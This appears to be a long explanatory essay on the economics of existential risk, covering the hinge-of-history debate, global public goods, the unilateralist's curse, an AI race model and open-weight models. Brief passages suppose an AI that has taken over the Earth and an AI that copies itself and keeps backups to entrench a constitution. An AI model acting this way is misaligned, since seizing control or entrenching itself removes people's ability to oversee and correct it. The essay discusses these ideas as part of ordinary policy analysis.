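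In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that used its resources optimally would move workers and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he points out that most of the feared risk comes from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

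He adds that real societies do not use their resources optimally, because each country would rather leave the cost of safety to others. If separate action keeps the risk high, common governance might end the time of perils, and the size of the stakes in the larger argument would depend partly on whether such governance can work.

Settling other planets would help mainly with natural dangers, and Ord puts the risk from those at only about one in ten thousand over the next century. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad sets aside the further possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. That is a large omission, given how much of the recent debate is about AI.

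The stakes can be large even if the danger is unlikely to pass. Suppose existential risk has a one in a hundred chance of falling to one in a million per century after two centuries, and otherwise stays at 20 per cent per century for ever. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent then adds about 160 centuries to humanity's expected future, nearly all of them from the unlikely case in which the risk falls. Thorstad's model cannot show whether such a small chance of a very long future should determine what people do now.

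### Whether the present is unusually influential

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". Many longtermists, who think the most important effects of present actions are those on the distant future, agree with him. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had the impression that many people he knew would put the chance that we are above 30 per cent. He thought this far too high.

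MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it to spend later. He therefore measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount directly at that time, rather than investing it. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers exceptional opportunities.

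One of MacAskill's arguments starts from base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With a hundred trillion people to come, it is still only one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person were among that million as if they were not. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides evidence with a factor of about three, and MacAskill did not see why informal arguments about the future should count for much more. He compared the hinge claim to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, where it is more reasonable to suspect that the pack was not shuffled.

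He also gave the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most existential risks. He argued that this person would have done better to pass money on to people today than to spend it. Since knowledge is still growing, people today should expect their successors to spend better too.

MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, where a single group can still affect everyone. Economic growth is also too fast to last, because even at 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid technological progress makes people more likely to find an invention that decides the future. He thought this suggested that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but did not show that they are alive now.

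Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the question. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will go on to have an enormous population, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. Allowing for early extinction greatly raises the starting probability that people alive now are among the most influential. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, a person alive now has at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Most of the remaining improbability comes from the size of the present population rather than its place in history, since a million people are only one in 7,700 of those now alive.

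Mogensen also found the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. And if investing has become more valuable as quickly as spending has, the historical trend gives no reason to wait.

By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that people who reasoned from the details of a situation had been right about Covid, solar power and AI more often than people who expected broad trends to continue. He also argued that the next five to ten years were special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

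The comparison with later centuries matters less to governments than to philanthropists, because a philanthropist can set money aside for the year 2200, while a government cannot wait until then to decide about a technology that a laboratory is about to build. Even if the present is far from the most influential time in history, it could still be the only time when anyone can prevent a particular disaster.

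### Lasting changes that are not catastrophes

Even if the future is long and people can affect it now, preventing catastrophe may not be the best way to improve it. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok is sound only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, a condition they call "Dichotomy". If that condition does not hold, making a surviving civilisation somewhat better could be worth more than making survival more likely.

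They divide the value of an action in two. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and P₁ the chance with it. Let K₀ and K₁ be the average value of the future in each case if humanity avoids catastrophe. The action is worth

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign comes from changing the risk, and the part after it comes from changing the quality of the future.

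Their example is a choice about world government. In it, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons, and a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a free future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the government's other effects subtract 5. Under Maxipok, creating the government is still the right choice. The figures are invented, but the example is awkward for anyone who wants to govern dangerous technology in common, because the government removes the risk as intended and still leaves humanity worse off.

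MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy, including Bostrom's suggestion that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, and that very rich people with sincere ideals might spend their wealth on "endless temples to their favoured god".

Another defence is that value has a ceiling. A world of a hundred billion happy and free people may be close to the best possible, in which case most futures that avoid disaster would be about equally good. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible might be the most valuable thing to do.

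It is also possible that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than nearly any other, so that only futures devoted to it would have much value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and the future could achieve any fraction of its possible value depending on how much each group controlled.

This matters only if such differences last. MacAskill and Assadi think that some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals had not drifted. If star systems prove easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space could also be permanent. These arguments depend on technologies that nobody has built, and no human institution has lasted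 more than a tiny fraction of the time in question.

Lasting improvements also need a long future to be worth much. With a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, making every century 5 per cent better adds only a fifth of one century's value. That is still twice the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, so an improvement could be worth more than a reduction in risk even if neither had astronomical value.

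One practical answer is for major new laws and global bodies to lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them, as MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution naturally expired after 19 years.

### How fast institutions move

Since Ord's estimate rests mostly on AI, the size of the stakes depends on how quickly and how far AI changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan earlier took a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal".

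Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Sceptics answer that the obstacle is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the obstacle but think the sceptics should also consider whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by allowing more of it to be done on computers.

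They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of sudden progress depend on. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

MacAskill agrees that institutions are slow, but sees this as the danger. He asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine the last hundred years of technology arriving in ten while people thought and governed at their usual speed. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the US government's discussions during the crisis, said that if the group had had only a day to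 decide, it would probably have taken much riskier action.

Which of them is right may depend on how AI is used. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals before it helps anyone, but someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't need any of these. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its worst harms. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents rather than rely mainly on making the models safe or restricting access to them.

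Ord's position is between the two. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a recent interview, Ord thinks that using AI to do AI research will probably not set off an explosion in capabilities, and that AI as capable as humans could easily be more than a decade away. But he finds an explosion credible enough to want preparations to begin now.

### Counting only people now alive

All the doubts so far concern the value of the distant future. Thorstad allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost just for the sake of people alive today, and his models do little to weaken the case for those efforts.

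Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, rest their case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they argue already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They say a democratic government cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation to lower the risk of existential catastrophe.

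The case can be strong even if it counts only the living citizens of one country. Suppose a country of 300 million people is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, and a programme would reduce the chance of everyone on Earth dying in the next decade by one in ten thousand. On average, the programme would prevent 30,000 deaths in that country, so it would be worth up to $300 billion to the country's citizens.

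Leaving out future people changes which dangers matter most. Extinction would be about ten times as bad as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, rather than millions of times as bad, so disasters that humanity would survive would matter much more relative to extinction. A slow slide into permanent stagnation would hardly count, because its victims are not yet alive. A long reflection lasting centuries would also be harder to justify, since everyone now alive would die before it ended.

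Much of the case for acting together still holds. The programme in the example would prevent about 800,000 deaths worldwide, some 770,000 of them in other countries. At the same $10 million a life, it would be worth $8 trillion to the world but only about $300 billion to a government that counted only its own citizens, so that government would turn it down if it cost $400 billion.

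## Why protection from existential risk is a global public good

A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will reject some measures that are worth far more to the world than they cost. Economists have had a general theory of this problem since 1954, when Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy.

Someone buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what that loaf is worth to him or her. With a public good, everyone enjoys the same unit at once, so its value is the sum of its values to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that a society should keep buying until the benefit of one more unit, added up over everybody, equals the cost of that unit:

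MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The marginal benefit (MB) is what each of n people or states gains from one more unit of protection, and the marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs. A self-interested state acting alone stops adding protection when its own MB equals MC, which is usually well short of the level that would be best for all n together.

Suppose that a safety measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of 50 states, or 100 in all. The world would gain ten times what it pays, so it should buy the measure. But a state that bought it alone would pay 10 and receive only 2, so no state would. If all 50 split the bill, each would pay 0.2 and gain 1.8 after paying its share.

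A group of six states could also fund the protection. If each paid 1.67, each would gain 0.33. The other 44 would each gain 2 without paying, so every state would rather free-ride. But free-riding is not quite inevitable. If one of the six pulled out, the other five would only break even by covering the full cost, so a state that knows the deal depends on it has some reason to stay. The states would still have to agree on which six should pay.

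When Bostrom applied this idea to existential risk in 2002, he thought that if states never shared the costs fairly, they should settle for any system that supplied roughly the right amount of protection. He also saw that money would not always be enough. If most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it, the ban might add little safety. Paying those few to sign a treaty might also fail because of strategic bargaining, even if the treaty would make everybody better off.

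The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) argued in a report for policymakers that protection from existential risk is a global public good, and that dangers which are improbable in any one year accumulate. In *The Precipice*, Ord roughly estimated how much individual countries would undervalue this protection. If Britain acts alone, it bears the whole cost but receives about a hundredth of the benefit, because it has less than 1 per cent of the world's people. Even a British government that served its citizens perfectly would therefore undervalue protection by a factor of 100. The factor is about 50 for Russia, 20 for the United States and 5 for China.

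### People who cannot pay

A world government would have no other states to free-ride on, but in 2013 Bostrom argued that it would still capture only the small fraction of the benefits that goes to people now alive. The 8 billion people alive today are less than one-millionth of his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives (8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶), so nearly all of the marginal benefit in Samuelson's sum belongs to people who do not yet exist.

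Bostrom thought future generations would willingly pay the present generation "astronomical sums" for a slight increase in its efforts to reduce existential risk, but they have no way to make the payment. Public borrowing solves a small part of this problem. A government that funds safety with long-term debt leaves part of the bill to taxpayers who are not yet born, and who would presumably rather inherit the debt than never exist. But this shares the bill with only the next few generations, and a present government still has to want to do it. Ord suggested to the Los Angeles Review of Books that parliaments might reserve seats for people who would represent future generations.

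The one-in-a-million figure is only as reliable as the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives. If Thorstad's estimate of five billion is closer, the people now alive are more than half of everyone with a stake. The problem between countries would be the same, so even someone who doubts that humanity has a long future should expect states to free-ride on each other.

### How contributions combine

How strongly a state is tempted to free-ride depends on how its contribution affects everyone's protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the main distinction in 1983, between weakest-link and best-shot goods. His weakest-link example was an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, so everyone's protection depends on the lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, he described a city with several anti-missile batteries and one incoming missile, where only the best shot counts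 because a single hit saves everybody.

Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter of the United Nations Development Programme's yearly report, includes examples of both kinds and of the ordinary summed kind. Cuts in greenhouse gases are summed, since a tonne cut by one country does as much good as a tonne cut by any other. Controlling a contagious disease is a weakest-link good, because an outbreak in the one country that cannot contain it endangers the rest. Stopping an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful diversion is enough.

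The example of the 50 states shows how much this matters. The table keeps the total cost at 10 and the total benefit at 100, and changes only how contributions combine.

| Kind of good | What one state pays for | Cost to that state | Benefit to that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | One fiftieth of the measure | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Best-shot | The whole measure | 10 | 2 |
| Weakest-link, if all the others have done their part | The last missing part | 0.2 | 2 |
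| Weakest-link, if another state has not done its part | A part that is useless by itself | 0.2 | 0 |

No state can free-ride on a weakest-link good, because a state that does too little loses the benefit too. Each state's willingness to pay depends on whether it trusts the others to do their part and whether they are able to. A rich country may therefore benefit from paying for a poor one. Every country had to keep guarding against smallpox, for example, until the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

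Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot ones. UNDP is more hopeful about best-shot goods, because one willing country is enough to supply them. Both can be right, depending on how the benefit is divided. If a measure costs 10 units and its 100 units of benefit are split equally among 50 states, each gains only 2 and none will buy it alone. But if one state would receive 12 of those units, it would pay for the measure itself and protect the others at no charge to them.

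### Prevention, response and resilience

A catastrophe has to get through several stages before it kills everyone, and people can try to stop it at each. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

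p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it becomes global if it does, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent, p is 0.1 per cent.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the danger, so the paper recommends asking which one people can halve the most times with a given sum. A large asteroid would do worldwide damage almost at once, so g, the chance that the disaster becomes global, is close to 1 and people can do little to lower it. Money is better spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies. For most other dangers, the cheap improvements in each layer eventually run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers.

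The formula also makes free-riding more tempting. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of spreading beyond a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratory work would halve the chance of spread, and a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material would halve the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Either alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. So when one country pays for safer laboratories, it weakens another country's reason to pay for the network.

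Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their classification does not cover free-riding. Combining it with Hirshleifer's gives a rough guide to where cooperation is hardest.

| Protection | Layer | How contributions combine | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Prevention | Best-shot | Each capable state waits for another |
| Holding back dangerous research | Prevention | Weakest-link | One state or laboratory goes ahead |
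| Discovering how to make a technology safe | Prevention | Mostly best-shot | Nobody pays for the research |
| Using safe methods everywhere | Prevention | Weakest-link | One developer leaves them out |
| Containing an outbreak | Response | Weakest-link | One country lacks the means |
| Building refuges | Resilience | Best-shot | Living people gain too little to pay |

Asteroid defence seems the easiest protection to provide, because one state can protect the whole world from smaller asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, without needing any other country's permission or money. But Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, list among the surprising facts in Ord's book that no method yet devised would deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction.

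Refuges would be stocked shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild. One successful refuge would be enough to save the species, so refuges are a best-shot good. A refuge would protect the lives of only the people inside it, but the public good is humanity's survival, and most of its beneficiaries are unborn. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report doubts about how much refuges would add, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

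Restraint is the hardest kind of global public good to secure. Barrett puts it in its own category because each country contributes by deciding not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons. Bostrom warned in 2013 that abandoning a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, since a single defector could cancel the benefits. He added that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group, or even every individual, within its borders.

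### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg called this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose that 20 laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus spread more easily, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 64 per cent.

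1. The chance that a given laboratory holds back is 0.95.
2. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.
3. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 0.64.

If 20 laboratories independently decide whether to publish a result, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and any one can publish alone, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will publish when it shouldn't. With 50 laboratories, the chance is 92 per cent. If the 20 instead voted and published only with a majority in favour, the chance of publishing by mistake would be about one in two billion.

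This can happen even if the laboratories are careful. Suppose that publishing would do 10 units of net harm, that each laboratory's estimate of the net benefit has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 units, and that each publishes if its estimate is above zero. A laboratory wrongly publishes only if it overestimates the benefit by more than 10 units, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, but any of the 20 laboratories can publish, so the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome.

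One remedy is for each laboratory to publish only when its estimate is above 7 units, which would bring the chance that any of them publishes back to about 5 per cent. If publication were in fact worth 10 units, at least one of the 20 estimates would almost certainly still be high enough for a laboratory to publish. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the others think, by talking to them or by asking what the group would decide.

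The 64 per cent figure holds only if the laboratories' mistakes are independent. If all 20 relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, so the chance of publication would be 5 per cent and voting would not help. Requiring agreement could also let a few mistaken objectors block publication when it would be good.

Physicists faced a version of this problem in 1939, when Szilard urged colleagues in several countries not to publish results that suggested a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Whether or not that was a mistake, one group's judgement settled the matter for all of them. Shulman and Thornley expect a similar problem with AI, where the developers who most underestimate a system's dangers are the most likely to release it.

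### Racing for a dangerous technology

The unilateralist's curse can arise from honest mistakes alone, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is about developers who understand the danger and cut corners anyway.

In one model of an AI race, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

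Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all have chosen the same level of safety.

1. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ.
2. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win, so the expected gain is x × s × e/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by x. The expected loss is x/n.
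4. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(n × e), or at complete safety if that works out above 1.

Suppose that every team knows every team's skill, that the leader is 0.1 ahead of the runner-up, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by dropping to just under 0.5, which would give it a score of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the runner-up would cut its safety. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, again up to a limit of 1.

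The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, averaged over the possible levels of skill.

| Teams | Enmity | If no team knows any team's skill | If every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both make disaster more likely. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that more information about where teams stand does too. Two teams that know they are nearly level will cut safety almost to nothing, while teams that don't know where they stand have less to gain from cutting it. The danger falls if skill varies more from team to team, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins.

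These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which teams choose only once, the winner takes everything, and more safety always means less speed. The model also includes only information about skill. Teams that could check each other's precautions might be able to make a bargain, which the model does not allow.

Enmity is the parameter that matters most for the larger argument. With two uninformed teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. An agreement to share the winner's gains would lower enmity, because losing would then be less bad for a team. This is a practical reason to share the gains from a dangerous technology, whether or not anyone is owed a share.

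### AI safety as a public good

In September 2024, AI scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement calling AI safety a global public good. They wanted states to prepare together for AI emergencies, developers to demonstrate the safety of their most capable models before releasing them, and funders to support independent research on safety and how to verify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adopted the phrase in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), which sets out the implications of the idea and the research still needed. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also cites the Venice statement as consistent with its own approach.

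"AI safety" can mean knowing how to make AI safe or actually making it safe. Once somebody publishes a good test for dangerous abilities, any developer can use it without leaving less for others. Persuading every developer to run the test and act on the result is a weakest-link problem. Research funding helps produce safety knowledge but may do little to get every developer to apply it. Whether AI itself is a public good is a separate question.

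*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives an example of free-riding on knowledge. Some training data probably makes AI models safer. If one developer pays to collect such data and others can benefit from it, each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay. The paper proposes identifying such data and making it public, which would also let outsiders look for problems in it. It also notes that the incentive to free-ride depends on how safety affects what customers buy. If customers will pay more for a safer model, a developer has a private reason to collect the data.

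In his Giblin lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Leigh argues that a firm earns profits or a strategic advantage from making its technology more capable, while much of the benefit of its defensive work goes to rivals and future generations. This leads to too much innovation in capability and too little in defence, even if the total amount of innovation is right.

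Some safety work may escape this problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, notes that certain safety advances give a developer very little competitive edge. Developers could therefore share them, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. This is most plausible for methods that add little time or expense. If a method adds six months of testing, a developer may be willing to share it but not want to be the only one using it.

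*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a joint international project on AI safety, partly because research on a public good may otherwise lack funds. The project would publish its safety findings, but member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Reserving some benefits for members is a standard way to discourage free-riding. It could be difficult here because a method that makes a model more reliable may be both a safety advance and a commercial one, and the project would have to decide whether to share it with non-members.

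### Whether large states would protect themselves anyway

Ord's factors show how much a state undervalues protection, but they do not show that it will spend too little on it. If a measure's benefit to the world is a hundred times its cost, a country that pays for it and receives a twentieth of the benefit still gets back five times what it spends.

Suppose that five safety projects cost 10 each and are worth 100, 60, 30, 12 and 8 to the world. By Samuelson's condition, the world should fund the first four. A state that receives a fifth of the benefits will fund the first two by itself, because they are worth 20 and 12 to it, but not the third, which is worth only 6. In general, a state whose share of the benefits is *a* will fund any project worth more to the world than 1/*a* times its cost. Large states are therefore likely to fund the most cost-effective projects and neglect others whose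 benefits to the world still exceed their costs.

Shulman and Thornley think a great many cost-effective ways to reduce the risk remain. They estimate that a set of American programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. After discounting for ten years at 7 per cent a year, the programmes are worth $646 billion to the United States. Counting only Americans already alive, they are worth about $510 billion.

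Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture also reports work by the economist Charles Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In Jones's main calculation, even people who cared nothing for future generations should be willing to spend more than 8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

States have spent far less than this. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and spending on catastrophic risks from AI was under $100 million a year when they wrote. Wiblin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the treaty against biological weapons had four support staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Any large country could easily have afforded to double that budget.

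Free-riding between states cannot explain why the United States would pass up programmes that would save enough American lives to justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley attribute this to the same problem within each country. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one bears much of the burden and receives little of the benefit, and politicians gain few votes by preventing disasters that voters find hard to imagine. The third step of the argument, that separate actors supply too little protection, is therefore more accurate as a description than as a complete explanation, and an international fund would not by itself correct neglect within countries.

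Shulman and Thornley believe that if governments spent as much as their own citizens' interests justified, they would reduce existential risk almost as much as a government devoted to the far future would. Those interests would already justify the most effective measures, and each further measure would reduce the risk by less. Bostrom's point about unborn beneficiaries therefore matters less in practice than his numbers suggest, though Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges, which would save few people now alive. They also consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same tenth of a point. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, but would become worthwhile if other countries contributed at least $354 billion.

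Self-interest protects less well when the danger comes from rivals. A large state can pay to make its own laboratories careful, but it may have no way to do the same in another large state. In the model of the race, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so each already has the strongest possible reason to avoid one. Yet the model still gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster when two teams each regard defeat as being as bad as disaster and neither knows who is ahead.

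## Whether the technology itself is a public good

Free-riding may lead the world to spend too little on protection from a dangerous technology, but that doesn't make the technology itself a public good. Peace between nuclear powers benefits everyone, and no state could reserve that benefit for its own citizens. But a nuclear warhead belongs to one state, which guards it closely, and few people think the value of peace is a reason to make warheads easier to get.

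How to govern the technology depends partly on what kind of good it is, because governments can ration a scarce good but may be unable to take back one that anyone can copy.

### Exclusion and rivalry

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is excludable if whoever holds it can, at a reasonable cost, keep others from using it. It is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Private goods, such as bread, are both excludable and rival, and public goods are neither. A subscription television channel is a "club good", because the broadcaster can exclude people but one more viewer takes nothing from the rest.

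| Technology | Can its holder keep others out? | Does one user leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published algorithm | No, unless a patent covers it | No | Public |
| Downloadable model weights | Barely | No | Nearly public |
| An AI model sold only as a service | Yes | A little, since each answer takes computer time | Club |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Private |
| A pathogen's published genome | No | No | Public |
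| A nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | Private |

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. The paper distinguishes "open-weight" models from "open-source" ones, which under the stricter definition also include their training data and code.

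People often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as open source. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot uses only the term "open weight", and that the model's licence requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Such a licence can restrain an identifiable company but does little to restrain an anonymous attacker, so it is least effective at excluding the people a developer would most want to exclude.

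Knowing how to make a pathogen or a nuclear weapon is different from having one. As Bostrom noted in 2002, the plants that make bomb material are large and easy to identify, so a government can hope to control nuclear weapons even after knowledge of the physics has spread. Someone who has a pathogen's genome still needs skill and laboratory equipment to make the organism, but nothing as large as a uranium enrichment plant.

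With software, having the recipe is almost the same as having the product, but even free weights need expensive machines to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who use K3 will therefore pay somebody else to run it. Willison found seven companies offering it through one online marketplace, mostly at the same price as Moonshot. Publishing the weights let other companies compete with Moonshot, but most customers were still buying a service that the seller could refuse them.

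### When free access raises the risk

The usual economic case for giving away a non-rival good is that serving an extra user costs nothing, so turning anyone away is a waste. This assumes the extra user doesn't endanger anybody.

Suppose each user of a biological design tool has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If 1,000 people use the tool, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. If a million people use it, the chance is 63 per cent. Each additional user leaves the tool just as useful to everybody else but adds to a risk that everyone bears. Free access would make the tool a public good in the economist's sense, but it would also make a catastrophe much more likely.

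The example leaves out the good that users might do. If the tool also helps people design vaccines, wider access could make an attack less likely to become a catastrophe. The decision to release it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on who gains first.

Restricting access has costs too. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, limited its model Mythos to chosen partners because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) pointed out that one company was in effect deciding who could use one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed. Some security experts and open-source developers thought the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses. Later in the year, OpenAI made a similar choice about its model Astra. OpenAI planned a broad release but initially reserved the model's most powerful cyber abilities for trusted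 testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can divide access this way only while it runs the model itself.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the choice between openness and secrecy at a time when most leading AI companies published much of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He reached different conclusions for different periods.

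Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the short term. Algorithms and software are non-rival, so free access lets more people benefit from them at little extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, a company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding new ones. But publishing also helps companies attract talented researchers, who want to build a reputation, and a mining company that shares a new technique can still profit from using it on its own ore. Bostrom thought that a developer who chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of requiring everyone to be open was unclear.

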